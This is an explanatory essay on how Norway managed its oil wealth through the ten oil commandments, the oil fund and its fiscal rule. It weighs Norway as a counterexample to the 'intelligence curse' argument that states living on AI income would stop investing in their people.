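# Norway as a counterexample to the resource curse, and what it shows about AI wealth

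## The resource curse and how Norway handled its oil

The resource curse is the tendency of countries rich in oil, gas or minerals to have slower growth, worse government or poorer citizens than other countries. Economists dispute how strong it is and what causes it. Norway is the best-known exception. In 1900 it was among the poorer countries of Europe. Since oil was found off its coast in 1969, it has become one of the richest, and it has saved much of the oil income in the world's largest state-owned investment fund.

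Some people who write about AI care about Norway because they expect advanced AI to bring states and firms an income like oil's, which depends little on the population's work. Norway is the standard counterexample to the "intelligence curse", the claim that states and firms with such an income will stop investing in people. Others want to copy Norway's oil fund so that the public would own a share of the profits from AI.

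### Rents, and the harm they can do

A resource rent is the income from a resource minus the cost of extracting it, counting a normal profit as a cost. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $30 to find and pump, including the company's normal profit, the rent is $40, which goes to whoever controls the field. Economists usually explain the resource curse by what this money does to the exchange rate and wages, to politics, and to the state's need for taxpayers.

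Dutch disease is the harm a resource boom does to other export industries by raising wages and the exchange rate. A furniture exporter in an oil country has to match the wages oil companies pay, and gets less in local money for each chair it sells abroad. The name comes from the Netherlands, where manufacturers became less competitive after the country began to export natural gas in the 1960s.

Resource rents also give people a reason to fight, whether within government or with weapons. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) cites research showing that diamonds have fuelled civil wars where people can gather them without advanced mining, but not where extracting them requires a proper mine. Similarly, onshore oil raises a country's risk of violent conflict. Offshore oil, which is easier to guard, has no such effect, and all of Norway's oil is offshore.

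Another problem is the rentier state, which lives mainly on rents rather than on taxing its people's work. Its rulers can pay the army and the civil service whether or not the population is educated and productive, so they have less reason to invest in people or listen to them. According to a passage from The Economist that Mehlum and colleagues quote, many oil-rich governments let the national oil company fund the budget and do not bother to collect taxes.

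Economists dispute how much of this shows up in the data. Over the four decades before 2011, countries with larger raw-material exports relative to GDP grew more slowly, and the correlation holds after controlling for starting income, openness to trade, investment and the quality of institutions. Mehlum and colleagues warn against reading it as cause and effect. An unmeasured factor may cause both, or slow growth may cause the dependence on resources, since a country where nothing else grows will end up relying on its mines. They also think it is more useful to ask what the successful resource-rich countries did differently than to focus on the average, because these countries include some of the richest and some of the poorest in the world.

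### Norwegian oil policy from 1969 to 2001

The American company Phillips Petroleum struck oil at Ekofisk, in the Norwegian part of the North Sea, in late 1969. Norway had no oil industry, but because it started late, it could learn from other countries. According to Gassco, the state company that operates Norway's gas pipelines, Norwegian politicians saw that resource wealth had led to short-term decisions, economic imbalances and loss of control elsewhere, and they took the warning seriously.

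On 7 June 1971 the industry committee of the Storting, Norway's parliament, issued recommendations that summed up oil policy in ten points, soon known as the "ten oil commandments". Norsk Oljemuseum, the national petroleum museum, credits the summary to the politician Rolf Hellem. The first point, and the most important according to Norsk Oljemuseum (2017), was national supervision and control of all activity on the Norwegian shelf. Other points called for companies to bring the oil ashore in Norway, for new industry based on it, for state involvement at every relevant level, and for a state oil company. None of the ten was about saving the oil revenue, and the worry in 1971 was that foreigners would run the industry and Norwegians would learn nothing from it.

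The Storting voted on 14 June 1972 to set up a state oil company, Statoil (now Equinor), and a separate regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, according to a timeline by the industry association Offshore Norge. The vote for Statoil was unanimous. Lerøen (2019), in *Statoil as a red thread in Norway’s oil model*, describes the result as a "tripartite" model, in which the government makes policy, the regulator supervises and the state company does business. The split matters because in many oil countries the national company came to do all three jobs.

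Foreign companies paid for the first exploration, and Norway let them drill only if they included Norwegian firms in their projects. Mehlum and colleagues call this a risky policy that could have left the country with permanently favoured and unproductive firms. Instead, the domestic industry reached the international frontier in about ten years. They credit the institutions that carried out the commandments more than the commandments themselves.

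The state collects the rent partly as an owner and partly through taxes. It holds direct stakes in oil and gas fields and a majority of the shares in Equinor. Since 1975 it has also charged oil companies a special tax on top of the ordinary corporate tax, which is 22%, and the two together now take 78% of each extra krone of profit. Such a high rate is workable because it falls on rent. Companies deduct their exploration and investment costs, so the state bears most of the loss on a dry well and takes most of the gain from a good one, and a field that covers its costs with a normal profit is still worth developing. The state's petroleum revenue for 2025 was NOK 695 billion, according to the budget tables in the Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Taxes accounted for NOK 384 billion, and the other NOK 311 billion came mostly from ownership.

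For the first two decades Norway saved little of this. It ran large external deficits in the 1970s to build up the industry, and then the oil price collapsed in 1986. Manufacturing shrank from 20% of GDP in the early 1970s to 12 or 13% in the early 1990s, then stabilised. Mehlum and colleagues attribute the decline partly to Asian competition, which hit every rich country, and partly to the oil income itself, which let Norway get by with fewer of its traditional exports. Norway therefore had at least mild Dutch disease before it had a fund. A commission that the Norwegian Government appointed in 2021 to study the fund's future traces the fund's design to hard lessons from economic policy in Norway and other countries in the 1970s and 1980s.

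The Storting passed the law creating the fund in 1990, but the state had no budget surplus to put in it for several years and made the first deposit in 1996. The fund is now called the Government Pension Fund Global, though it pays no pensions directly, and most Norwegians call it the oil fund. In 2001 Norway added the last part of the system, a fiscal rule under which the state should, over time, spend no more of the fund than its expected return after inflation. The government then expected a return of 4% a year, and has expected 3% since the 2018 budget.

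### How the fund works

The state puts all its net income from oil and gas into the fund, so ministries cannot keep any of it for their own projects. This income consists of taxes, dividends and the proceeds of the state's own fields, less what the state spends on petroleum activities. The central bank, Norges Bank, invests the money in shares, bonds and property. The Storting and the government set the broad strategy, including a benchmark index that the bank has to stay close to, and the bank picks the individual investments. The aim is the highest return at an acceptable risk. The fund is not meant to serve regional, industrial or foreign policy, and politicians who want money for those purposes must get it through the budget.

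Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, mainly to avoid Dutch disease. Oil companies earn dollars and euros, and if the state converted it all into kroner and spent it at home, it would push up the exchange rate and bid workers away from other exporters. Buying foreign shares with foreign currency avoids both effects. It also spreads the risk, because a country whose public revenue already depends on the North Sea gains little safety from owning more Norwegian companies.

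Money comes out in one way only, as a transfer to the central government budget, which the Storting votes on each year. The transfer covers the non-oil deficit, the gap between what the state spends and what it raises from everything except petroleum. The Ministry of Finance set out these flows in its 2026 budget proposal, with estimates for 2025 and 2026:

| NOK billion | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
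| Net oil and gas income into the fund | 702.2 | 663.6 | 521.3 |
| Transfer from the fund to the budget | 346.5 | 487.6 | 452.2 |
| Net addition | 355.7 | 176.0 | 69.1 |
| Interest and dividends earned by the fund | 402.8 | 428.1 | 461.0 |

The fiscal rule uses the structural non-oil deficit, an estimate of what the gap would be in an ordinary year, rather than the actual transfer. For 2026 the difference was unusually large. The state had ended an old scheme for deducting tax from wages, so extra tax payments would arrive early in the year and reduce the transfer to NOK 452 billion, while the structural deficit was NOK 579 billion. In a recession, by contrast, tax revenue falls and more money leaves the fund, but this does not break the rule.

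If the fund earns 3% a year after inflation and the state spends 3%, the fund keeps its purchasing power for ever, and the oil becomes a permanent income. Any new oil money makes the fund larger. The rule caps spending as a share of the fund, so the amount the state can spend rises as the fund grows. The fund reached NOK 2,000 billion in 2007 and stood at close to NOK 12,000 billion when the Norwegian Government's commission wrote its report. On 30 September 2026 it was worth NOK 22,014 billion, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) by the public broadcaster NRK, or more than 2 trillion dollars, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026). Financial returns, rather than oil, account for about 80% of the increase between the start of 2024 and the start of 2026. The commission says luck played a part,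 since the fund bought many of its shares when they were moderately priced.

### What Norway spends from it

In May 2026 the government proposed spending NOK 579 billion of fund money that year, or 2.7% of the fund's value at the start of the year (Ministry of Finance, *Key figures in the Revised National Budget 2026*, 2026). That implies a fund of about NOK 21,400 billion. A 3% limit would have allowed about NOK 643 billion. The proposal was about NOK 64 billion below that limit, a difference equal to three quarters of what Norway had set aside for Ukraine that year. Under the old assumption of 4%, the limit would have been about NOK 858 billion. In June the parties in the Storting agreed on the original budget's figure of NOK 584 billion, which also rounds to 2.7%.

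Norway deliberately spends less than 3% of the fund in normal years. The Ministry of Finance estimates that if the state spends 2.7% in those years, extra spending in bad years will bring the average to about 3%. The fund's value also swings with the stock market. It fell from above NOK 20,000 billion in February 2025 to just under NOK 18,000 billion in April. A government that spent exactly 3% of the latest value would have had to cut about NOK 60 billion from its plans within two months, then restore it after the summer. Under the rule, governments should therefore adjust spending gradually, over several years, when the fund's value changes sharply.

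The rule still lets a Norwegian government spend a good deal more each year as long as share prices rise. Structural spending from the fund rose from NOK 410 billion in 2024 to the NOK 579 billion proposed for 2026, an increase of about 40% before adjusting for inflation. As a percentage of the fund, it rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%, by the ministry's estimate that autumn.

For 2027 the government proposed NOK 608.4 billion, again 2.7%, according to *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026) in the engineering weekly Teknisk Ukeblad. The minority Labour government needed the votes of four other parties and might have fallen without a majority. Skipperø (2026), in *Enige om statsbudsjett etter lang natt*, reports talks that ran through the weekend until the morning of the day the Storting was due to vote. The Greens, the last party to sign, had held out for stricter limits on oil exploration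 near the Arctic ice, among other things. The parties' agreement, *Budsjettavtale om statsbudsjettet for 2027* (2026), dated 7 December 2026, adds NOK 7.4 billion of oil money, little more than 1%, raising the total to about NOK 615.8 billion. Arbeiderpartiet's *Enighet om budsjett*, Labour's announcement of the November deal on which the agreement rests, puts the withdrawal at an unchanged 2.7%.

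The fund pays for roughly a fifth of all public spending in Norway. Spending from the fund in 2026 equals 12.6% of mainland GDP, which excludes petroleum and ocean shipping. Statistics Norway puts all public spending in 2025, excluding the fund's own costs, at 60% of mainland GDP. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 21%. The Ministry of Finance gives a higher figure of 26.8% for the 2026 proposal because it measures a share of the central government budget, which leaves out what municipalities and counties pay for from their own taxes and fees.

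Taxes on the rest of the economy pay for most of the remainder. Norwegians and their businesses paid just over 40% of mainland GDP in taxes and social contributions in 2025, not counting petroleum taxes. Norway is therefore far from a rentier state, though the share has gradually fallen, from an average of 44.3% in the first decade of the century to 42% in the second.

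## Norway as a rebuttal to the intelligence curse

### Why states and companies invest in people

Drago and Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) starts by asking why states and companies look after ordinary people at all. Their answer is that people bring in money and can threaten those in power. A government that lives on income tax gains from building schools, because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. It also has to worry that citizens will vote it out or revolt. Companies need people too, which is why Silicon Valley firms have offered programmers free meals and laundry.

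Drago and Laine argue that rentier states neglect their people because resource rents weaken the financial motive to invest in them. Their main example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals. An estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. The $24 trillion is a poor measure of rents, since nobody earns anything from minerals still in the ground, but Drago and Laine estimate that the Congolese state gets about a third of its revenue from mining.

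AI that can replace human labour would remove any financial motive for a state to invest in its people. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, staff the ministries and serve in the army. If AI systems and robots did all this work more cheaply, the state could live on taxes from AI companies and their corporate customers, and it would earn nothing extra from a healthy or educated population. Oil states also have a reason to build other industries because oil runs out, whereas AI does not run out and keeps improving.

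Drago and Laine think competition would bring this about even if nobody wanted it. They imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Companies that buy it stop hiring junior staff, then cut one layer of staff after another, and companies that refuse lose business to them. States are under similar pressure, because a government that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind a rival that did not.

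AI would also make ordinary people less of a threat to the state. A state with advanced AI could spot nearly every plot against it, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. Drago and Laine therefore expect that, unless someone intervenes, society will look like the worst rentier states, with a few people very rich and the rest poor.

They argue from history that such incentives usually win in the long run, drawing partly on work by McInnes and colleagues on how technology shapes states. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population. Power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

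### What a single counterexample can refute

Norway is a counterexample because it is a rich democracy that took in huge rents while its people did well. Its GDP per person is about $90,000, behind only city-states, tax havens and Switzerland, according to The Economist's *Can a country get too rich?* (2026).

The case is strongest as a comparison over time. The oil fund paid for less than 5% of government spending in 2008 and a fifth by 2025. If income that does not depend on people's work makes a state neglect them, Norway should have become less generous as that share grew. Instead, The Economist complains that Norwegian politicians spend too freely, above all on health care. Slashdot's *Can a Country Be Too Rich?*, which summarizes a Bloomberg article, reports that Norway also spends $20,000 per student, compared with an average of $14,000 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

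Norway therefore refutes the claim that a state with large rents will always neglect its people. Drago and Laine sometimes come close to this claim, as when they write that rentier states have "no incentive" to pay or invest in regular people. But they also say that elections provide such an incentive. A Norwegian government that let the schools decay would expect to lose office, even if oil revenue were high.

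But Drago and Laine claim only that neglect is likely if nobody acts. In their introduction they reject the view that the curse is inevitable, and they later add that culture, governments and institutions can resist an economic incentive for a long time. One country cannot refute a claim about what is likely. If nine out of ten states with large rents neglected their people, Norway could be the tenth. Showing that neglect is unlikely would require looking at how citizens fared across many such states.

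Drago and Laine bring up Norway themselves. They call its record a "resource miracle" and note that it ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, a UN measure of income, education and life expectancy. Norway managed this, they write, through "excellent governance alone", since it had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. They think few countries could do the same.

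One case is not enough to support the word "alone." Norway also had the advantages of offshore oil and a late start, and its history cannot show how much each mattered.

The essays also describe Norway inconsistently. They list it with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as a rentier state that gets most of its earnings from resources, yet they put oil's share of Norwegian state revenue at about 30%. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, and Drago and Laine write that once taxes on AI make other countries' revenue look like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or Congo, the intelligence curse is taking hold. But citizens' lives differ enormously among those three countries, so the makeup of a state's revenue is a poor guide to how it will treat its people.

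The 30% figure also shows the main weakness of the rebuttal. Ordinary taxes still pay for most of Norway's public spending, so the government loses money when people are sick, badly educated or out of work. Norway shows that a democracy can add large rents to an ordinary tax base and keep investing in its people, but not what a democracy would do if it no longer needed their work, which is the situation that worries Drago and Laine. They also fear that a generous country would fall behind its rivals in a race to build AI, and Norway's welfare spending has not made it fall behind a rival state.

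Few named writers have used Norway to argue in detail against the essays. The reply under *The intelligence curse*, the Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the series, proposes binding AI systems to a treaty and does not mention Norway.

A related argument in forum discussions is that many of the failed rentier states were poor or badly organised before they had any resource income, and that it is easier to leave people poor than to take away what they already have. For example, a government will meet more resistance if it closes a school than if it never builds one. If this is right, Norway is a better guide than Congo to what would happen in the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. But the argument gives no reason to expect this resistance to protect people for generations, because they gradually forget what they used to have.

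### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Autocracies with similar rents have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person.

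| | Deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman (child mortality) | 159 | 9 | 32 (Middle East) |
| Equatorial Guinea (infant mortality) | 263 | 109 | 89 (sub-Saharan Africa) |

Sultan Qaboos expanded Oman's public services quickly, and child mortality fell by 94%. In Equatorial Guinea, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle kept the oil money, the state barely existed outside the security services, and infant mortality fell by 59%. The two countries' rents match only from 1995, while the mortality figures start in 1971, so part of the difference may have arisen before then. Even so, the size of the rents is hard to credit as the explanation for so wide a gap.

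Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers, who want above all to stay in power, keep as much of the money as they safely can and pay for welfare when they fear a revolt. This fits Drago and Laine's account of why states care about people, because fear led rulers to provide hospitals and schools where their financial motive was weak.

Drago and Laine nevertheless advise against relying on Oman's path. A ruler who buys off the population still has no financial reason to invest in it, and could return to repression once the danger has passed. Oman only weakly supports that worry, since its child mortality fell over four decades. Their stronger objection is that AI would let a state detect and crush a revolt, so its rulers would have less to fear. They conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI will suffer the curse, and that democracy is probably necessary to avoid it.

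### Whether Norway escaped the resource curse

The rebuttal holds only if Norway benefited from oil, or at least suffered no serious harm from it. In 1900 Norwegian income per head was about 40% below Denmark's, but in 2006 it was 12% above. Norway also kept income inequality low, which Mehlum and colleagues count as part of its success.

The comparison with Denmark is weaker evidence than it looks. It begins almost 70 years before the Ekofisk discovery, so some of the catching up may have had nothing to do with oil. GDP also includes the value of the oil, so pumping it can lift a country's GDP above its neighbours' even if the rest of the economy does no better than before. Norwegian growth also slowed in the late 1990s, which could have been a delayed effect of Dutch disease.

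Norway might have become about as rich without oil. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth* argues that the country "would almost surely have achieved a comparable economic success" by putting its increasingly well-educated workforce to other uses. Without the oil wealth and the strong krone, it would probably have built up more high-tech firms, as its neighbours did. Nobody can observe a Norway without oil, so the estimate depends on how closely the country would have followed Denmark and Sweden.

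If VoxEU is right, Norwegians gained less from oil than their income suggests, and people who want to copy Norway should expect smaller gains. The rebuttal to the intelligence curse still holds, because it only requires that the Norwegian state kept investing in its people after the oil money arrived.

### Bech Holte's critique

The best-known attack on Norway's success story is *Landet som ble for rikt* ("The Country That Became Too Rich"), published in January 2025 by Martin Bech Holte, an economist who used to run McKinsey's Norwegian office. The book sold 56,000 copies in a country of 5.6 million people, according to Ynetnews' *The hidden cost of prosperity*. Bech Holte argues that oil money has made the economy less productive and the public sector bloated. *Vil ta oppgjør med Martin Bech Holte i motbok* (Wangberg, 2026) reports that the remedies he proposes in this book and its sequel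 include large tax cuts and cutting several hundred billion kroner from public spending.

Some of the evidence is about waste. The Economist, which largely agrees with Bech Holte, reports that Oslo's new Munch museum opened ten years late and $200 million over budget. It also reports that medical services cost 30% more in Norway than in the European Union, and that Denmark, which spends about as much per person on health, has cut waiting times for routine operations twice as fast. Nearly one in ten Norwegians in their twenties are unemployed, compared with one in twenty Danes. Bech Holte adds that Norwegians take 27.5 sick days a year, the most in the OECD, and that their children score below the OECD average in international tests.

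These comparisons suggest that Norway gets poor value for some of its money, but they are weaker evidence that oil is the cause. In *Ny bok vil knuse myter om norsk økonomi* (Østlie, 2026), one of Bech Holte's critics dates the decline that Bech Holte describes to the years after 2013. Withdrawals from the fund grew quickly in that period, which fits the theory. But the oil price also collapsed in 2014, which hurt Norwegian companies that supply the oil industry, regardless of state spending.

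Bech Holte also estimates the damage in kroner, in Kagge's *Korrigerte sider fra Alternativt statsbudsjett 4 opplag* (2025), a set of corrected pages from the sequel. Capital productivity, which is output divided by the stock of buildings, machines and other capital, fell by just over 8% in about 15 years. He counts the whole fall as lost income, which comes to NOK 380 billion on a mainland GDP of NOK 4,200 billion. That would be nearly as much as the NOK 430 billion he says Norway received from the fund in 2024.

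The calculation is seriously flawed because a fall in capital productivity is a loss only if the money would have earned more elsewhere. Capital productivity falls whenever capital grows faster than output, which can happen while better equipment makes workers more productive. The NOK 430 billion is also higher than the Ministry of Finance's figures for both the actual transfer and structural spending in 2024.

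Other numbers have become less accurate as journalists passed them on. According to Ynetnews, Norway spends nearly twice the OECD average on each pupil, but the figures in Slashdot's summary imply that it spends about 43% more than the average. Claims about productivity also vary. Slashdot reports that its growth was the slowest among wealthy nations over two decades, The Economist reports that growth has stopped, and according to Østlie, Bech Holte says productivity has fallen. Slow growth would be much less alarming than a fall.

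Several Norwegian critics object to Bech Holte's use of statistics. The economist Ali Esbati, a former member of the Swedish parliament for the Left Party, edited a book of essays in response. In *For rikt for hvem?*, he questions whether Norwegian productivity growth is weak and whether the public sector is swelling. In Østlie's interview, he says that Bech Holte uses figures misleadingly, and he disputes Bech Holte's claim that Sweden's economic reforms were a great success. In *Fakta om rikdom*, a review of Esbati's book in the left-wing newspaper Klassekampen, Skarstein (2026) accuses Bech Holte of misleading statistics and glaring inconsistencies.

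These critics are mostly on the left and have political reasons to defend public spending. Øystein Olsen, a former governor of the central bank, is harder to dismiss as partisan. According to Ghanizadeh (2026), in *Bokanbefaling*, Olsen goes through the errors in Bech Holte's method and analysis one by one in *Vårt rike land* ("Our Rich Country"). Bech Holte also has academic supporters. Eskeland (2025), in *Government wealth can weaken private effort*, welcomes a debate about whether oil wealth has made Norway less interested in private owners who risk their own money.

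Even if Bech Holte were right about everything, Norway would still be a counterexample to the claim that states with large rents always neglect their people. He complains that the state spends too much on its people and gets too little for it. That would be a mild resource curse, with slower growth and some waste, in a country that still pays for everyone's schooling and health care.

The Economist argues that politicians are more accountable when they have to ask voters for money, which is closer to Drago and Laine's theory. Oil income seems to have weakened this check in Norway without removing it. For example, renovating the parliament building took four years instead of one and cost six times as much as expected.

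## Whether Norway's preconditions would hold with advanced AI

When Norway found oil in 1969, it already had a stable democracy, a capable and largely honest civil service, independent courts, a free press and strong unions. *Avoiding the resource curse the case Norway* (Holden, 2013) concentrates on how the country managed its petroleum revenue. But that management depended on the institutions in charge of it, and a country without them could pass the same laws and get much worse results. AI might also weaken the institutions a country already has.

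### What Norway had before oil

Norway's institutions developed partly around its earlier natural resources. From about 1900 the country made more and more use of its timber, fish and hydroelectric power, while more of its people gained the vote. The new industries produced a labour movement, which wanted a political system that would spread the benefits widely. In their 2011 paper, Mehlum and colleagues argue that by the time oil arrived, so many groups had a say in parliament that no narrow interest could take the wealth for itself.

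Norwegian parties also had a selfish reason to agree on oil policy. The cabinet changed 15 times between 1970 and 2011, and 13 of those changes moved power between the Social Democrats and the centre-right. A government that expects to lose office soon is better off choosing a policy its opponents will keep.

Even with good institutions, Norway has not managed all its resources well. VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil* describes the country's management of its fish stocks as poor.

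Researchers are cautious about whether other countries can copy Norway. According to *Will good governance cure the resource curse*, an article by Norway's aid agency, Norad, the researcher Stevens told an audience that the only way to replicate Norway's experience was to start with 4.5 million Norwegians. *Can Norway Be a Role Model for Natural Resource Abundant Countries?* concludes that Norway's lessons are useful only to those who understand the particular country trying to learn them. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance* compares eight oil countries and finds that Norway's split between ministry, regulator and state company works best where politicians face real competition and the state is already fairly capable.

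Mehlum and colleagues think the oil fund works because most Norwegians prefer public services to tax cuts, care about future generations and trust the government with the money. They write that none of this is true in many poor countries.

These warnings are mostly about developing countries. The United States and other rich democracies look much more like Norway in 1969 than like Nigeria, so they might handle a windfall from AI as well as Norway handled oil.

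### Oil discoveries and democracy

Some evidence suggests that oil harms established democracies less than other countries. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 developing countries, not including Norway. They compared each country's democracy score, on a scale from −10 to 10, with that of a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of countries that had similar incomes, economies and levels of democracy beforehand but had not had the same oil shock. To check whether a gap could be due to chance, they ran the same test on countries that had had no shock.

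Six of the 12 countries became less democratic than their twins, and the gap was lasting and statistically significant. About 25 years after its shock, Cameroon scored −4 and its twin scored 5. Only India and Colombia had been highly democratic beforehand, and neither changed significantly, though two countries are weak evidence for a general rule.

Some of the twins are also questionable. Vietnam's twin is 36% Bulgaria and 12% Portugal, and both became democracies for reasons unrelated to a lack of oil. Part of the gap between Vietnam and its twin therefore probably reflects the end of communism in Eastern Europe.

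The study is also a poor guide to AI because it examines the effects of a peak in oil discoveries, after which a country finds less oil each year. Masi and Ricciuti suggest that rulers then shut out rivals to keep what is left for themselves, though they did not test this explanation. Income from AI would more likely grow than shrink. A ruler might still want to keep rivals away from a growing income, but the study does not show that.

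### How good institutions have to be

In *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (2006), Mehlum, Moene and Torvik estimated how good a country's institutions must be for resources to do no harm. They compared the average growth of GDP per person in 87 countries from 1965 to 1990. They measured resources by raw-material exports as a share of national income in 1970. For institutions, they averaged five indexes into a score from 0 to 1, covering the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that the state will seize property or break contracts. After controlling for starting income, openness to trade and investment, they found:

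effect of resources on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality

The result is in percentage points of growth per year, for a country whose resource exports rise from nothing to 100% of national income. Dividing by ten gives the effect of a more realistic rise of 10% of national income:

| Country | Institutional quality | Effect on annual growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | −0.96 |
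| Venezuela | 0.56 | −0.57 |
| Botswana | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| Norway | 0.96 | +0.04 |

The effect of resources on growth is zero when institutional quality is 0.93 (14.34 / 15.40). Fifteen countries passed this threshold, including Norway, the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. For Norway the formula gives almost no effect, which suggests that Norway avoided the curse, but not that resources made it grow much faster.

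The data are weak evidence about Norwegian oil, because the resource measure dates from 1970, before production began. The regression uses Norway's raw-material exports from that year, which were worth 10% of national income and came from older industries such as fish, timber and metals. Similarly, Botswana's figure is 5%, though diamonds later made up 40% of its GDP. None of the 15 countries above the threshold had a figure higher than 18%, so the study cannot show whether good institutions would withstand a much larger windfall.

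The threshold also depends heavily on the test used. Without the African countries, it is 0.99, which Norway narrowly misses, and the link between institutions and the effect of resources is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. If resources include only minerals such as oil, the threshold falls to 0.60. Trinidad and Tobago would then pass, yet *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik 2009) lists it among the countries that reportedly failed to escape the curse. The general pattern that resources do more harm where institutions are bad is better supported than any particular threshold.

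Even the general pattern may not be causal, since countries with good and bad institutions differ in many other ways. If two countries export the same amount of copper, the poorer one also counts as richer in resources, because the exports are a larger share of its economy. Torvik, one of the three economists who ran the regression, writes that nobody yet knows how much resources slow growth.

A later study, Smith's *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), found no economic curse. It tracked countries that had not been rich in resources before making major discoveries since 1950. GDP per person rose once extraction began and stayed higher in the long run. Education improved and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions suffered. If Smith is right, the curse is mainly political. That would still be a concern with AI, because citizens could become richer while losing the means to protect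 their gains.

### Producers and grabbers

The 2006 paper also contains a model of why institutions matter, in which a country has N entrepreneurs and a resource rent of R. Each entrepreneur either runs a firm as a "producer" or becomes a "grabber", who spends all their time trying to capture the rent, for example by bribing officials. Institutions determine λ, the ratio of the rent each producer receives to the rent each grabber receives. If λ is 0, grabbers take all the rent. If it is 0.5, a grabber gets twice as much rent as a producer, and if it is 1, grabbing brings no extra rent.

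Suppose everyone produces. Each entrepreneur then earns a profit of π(N) from the firm, plus an equal share of the rent, R/N. One who switched to grabbing would lose the profit but receive 1/λ times as much rent, or R/(λN). Nobody gains by switching as long as R/(λN) is no more than π(N) + R/N, which means that λ must be at least:

λ* = R / (R + Nπ(N))

Here Nπ(N) is the total profit from production. If this profit is 100, the threshold is 0.09 with rents of 10, 0.5 with rents of 100, and 0.9 with rents of 900. Larger rents therefore require better institutions, unless profits from production grow too.

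An extra krone of rent adds a krone to national income in a country above the threshold, but extra rent makes a country below it poorer. The rent draws some entrepreneurs from production into grabbing, which reduces demand for what the remaining firms sell. Those firms' profits fall, so more entrepreneurs switch to grabbing, and the country loses more output than it gained in rent.

Mehlum and colleagues did not build the model for AI, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. λ also differs from the regression's index of institutional quality, so Norway's score of 0.96 on that index does not mean it would pass a threshold of 0.9 in the model.

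With that caution, the model suggests that institutions good enough for oil might not be good enough for AI. A country with a λ of 0.8 would be safe with rents of 100 but not with rents of 900. The outcome would depend on who profits from AI. If a few companies kept most of the gains, R would rise and so would the threshold. If AI were cheap and many competing firms made money by using it, Nπ(N) would rise too. If R and Nπ(N) both rose tenfold, the threshold would stay the same.

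The examples with rents of 100 and 900 also fall outside the cases that Mehlum and colleagues analysed. They assumed that some entrepreneurs would produce even under the worst institutions, which is only possible if rents are smaller than total production profits. With larger rents, a country could pass the threshold and still get stuck with every entrepreneur grabbing, because none would gain by being the first to produce.

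### Norway still needed its workers

The model assumes that firms need workers. AI might change that, and Norway's history offers little guidance on what would follow. The share of Norwegian adults in the labour force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, even as oil income grew. Much of the increase came from women, whose participation roughly doubled from less than 40% in the 1950s.

Public spending helped to bring this about. The state subsidised higher education in the 1960s and expanded day care in the 1970s, which made it easier for women to take paid jobs, many of them in public services. In their 2011 paper, Mehlum and colleagues conclude that the welfare state increased the supply of labour, contrary to the popular view. The spending therefore partly paid for itself, because day care allowed more parents to work and pay tax. If AI did most jobs more cheaply than people, day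 care would still benefit families but would bring the state little or no extra tax.

The oil industry also needed skilled people. Drilling in deep, stormy water forced Norwegian companies to develop advanced technical skills, which they later sold abroad, for example in waters about 2,000 metres deep off Angola. Oil therefore raised the demand for educated Norwegians, whereas the intelligence curse argument is about AI that would reduce the demand for educated people.

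Workers also helped prevent misuse of the oil money. Unions have branches inside the oil companies, where members can see and object to mismanagement and corruption. Unions and employers also negotiated wages centrally, which limited how far oil money could widen pay gaps. Much of a union's influence comes from its ability to stop work, and a strike would achieve little at a company that could use AI to run without its staff.

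Masi (2024) finds that rents from resources concentrated in a few places, such as oil, can also reduce a state's capacity to raise other taxes. Norway has mostly avoided this. Ordinary taxes still pay for most of its public spending, so the state has always depended on its people's labour.

### Votes without wages

One reply to the worry about labour is that votes, laws and constitutional rights do not depend on having a job. Rich democracies pay for pensioners who will never work again, partly because they vote. But most workers expect to become pensioners, so they have their own reason to support pensions, and their taxes help pay for them. In a country where most people had no work, they would have to rely on their voting power alone.

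Voters would still have a clear interest in sharing the money. Suppose a government has a windfall of 1,000 kroner per person and can spend it on public services or a tax cut. If everyone pays the same tax rate, a person with 80% of the average income would get 800 kroner from the tax cut or services worth 1,000. More than half of voters earn less than the average, because a few very high incomes pull it up, so the majority should prefer services. Mehlum and colleagues offer this as a theory and note that Norwegian spending on services and benefits did grow after the oil discoveries.

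The argument works at least as well for AI. If AI moved income from wages to the owners of a few companies, the typical voter's income would fall further below the average, and the advantage of services over tax cuts would grow for that voter. The majority would then have a stronger reason to vote for sharing, but whether it got its way would depend on elections staying fair.

Another reply is that rich democracies will have their institutions in place before AI wealth arrives, as Norway did before oil. The results for India and Colombia are mildly encouraging, as is the regression, in which the United States scores 0.98. But a windfall can give politicians a reason to attack the institutions that constrain them. Torvik describes research on timber booms in South-East Asia, during which politicians deliberately dismantled the bodies that protected the forests. Norwegian parties compromised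 on oil partly because each expected to lose power before long. A government that could use AI to stay in office would have much less reason to compromise.

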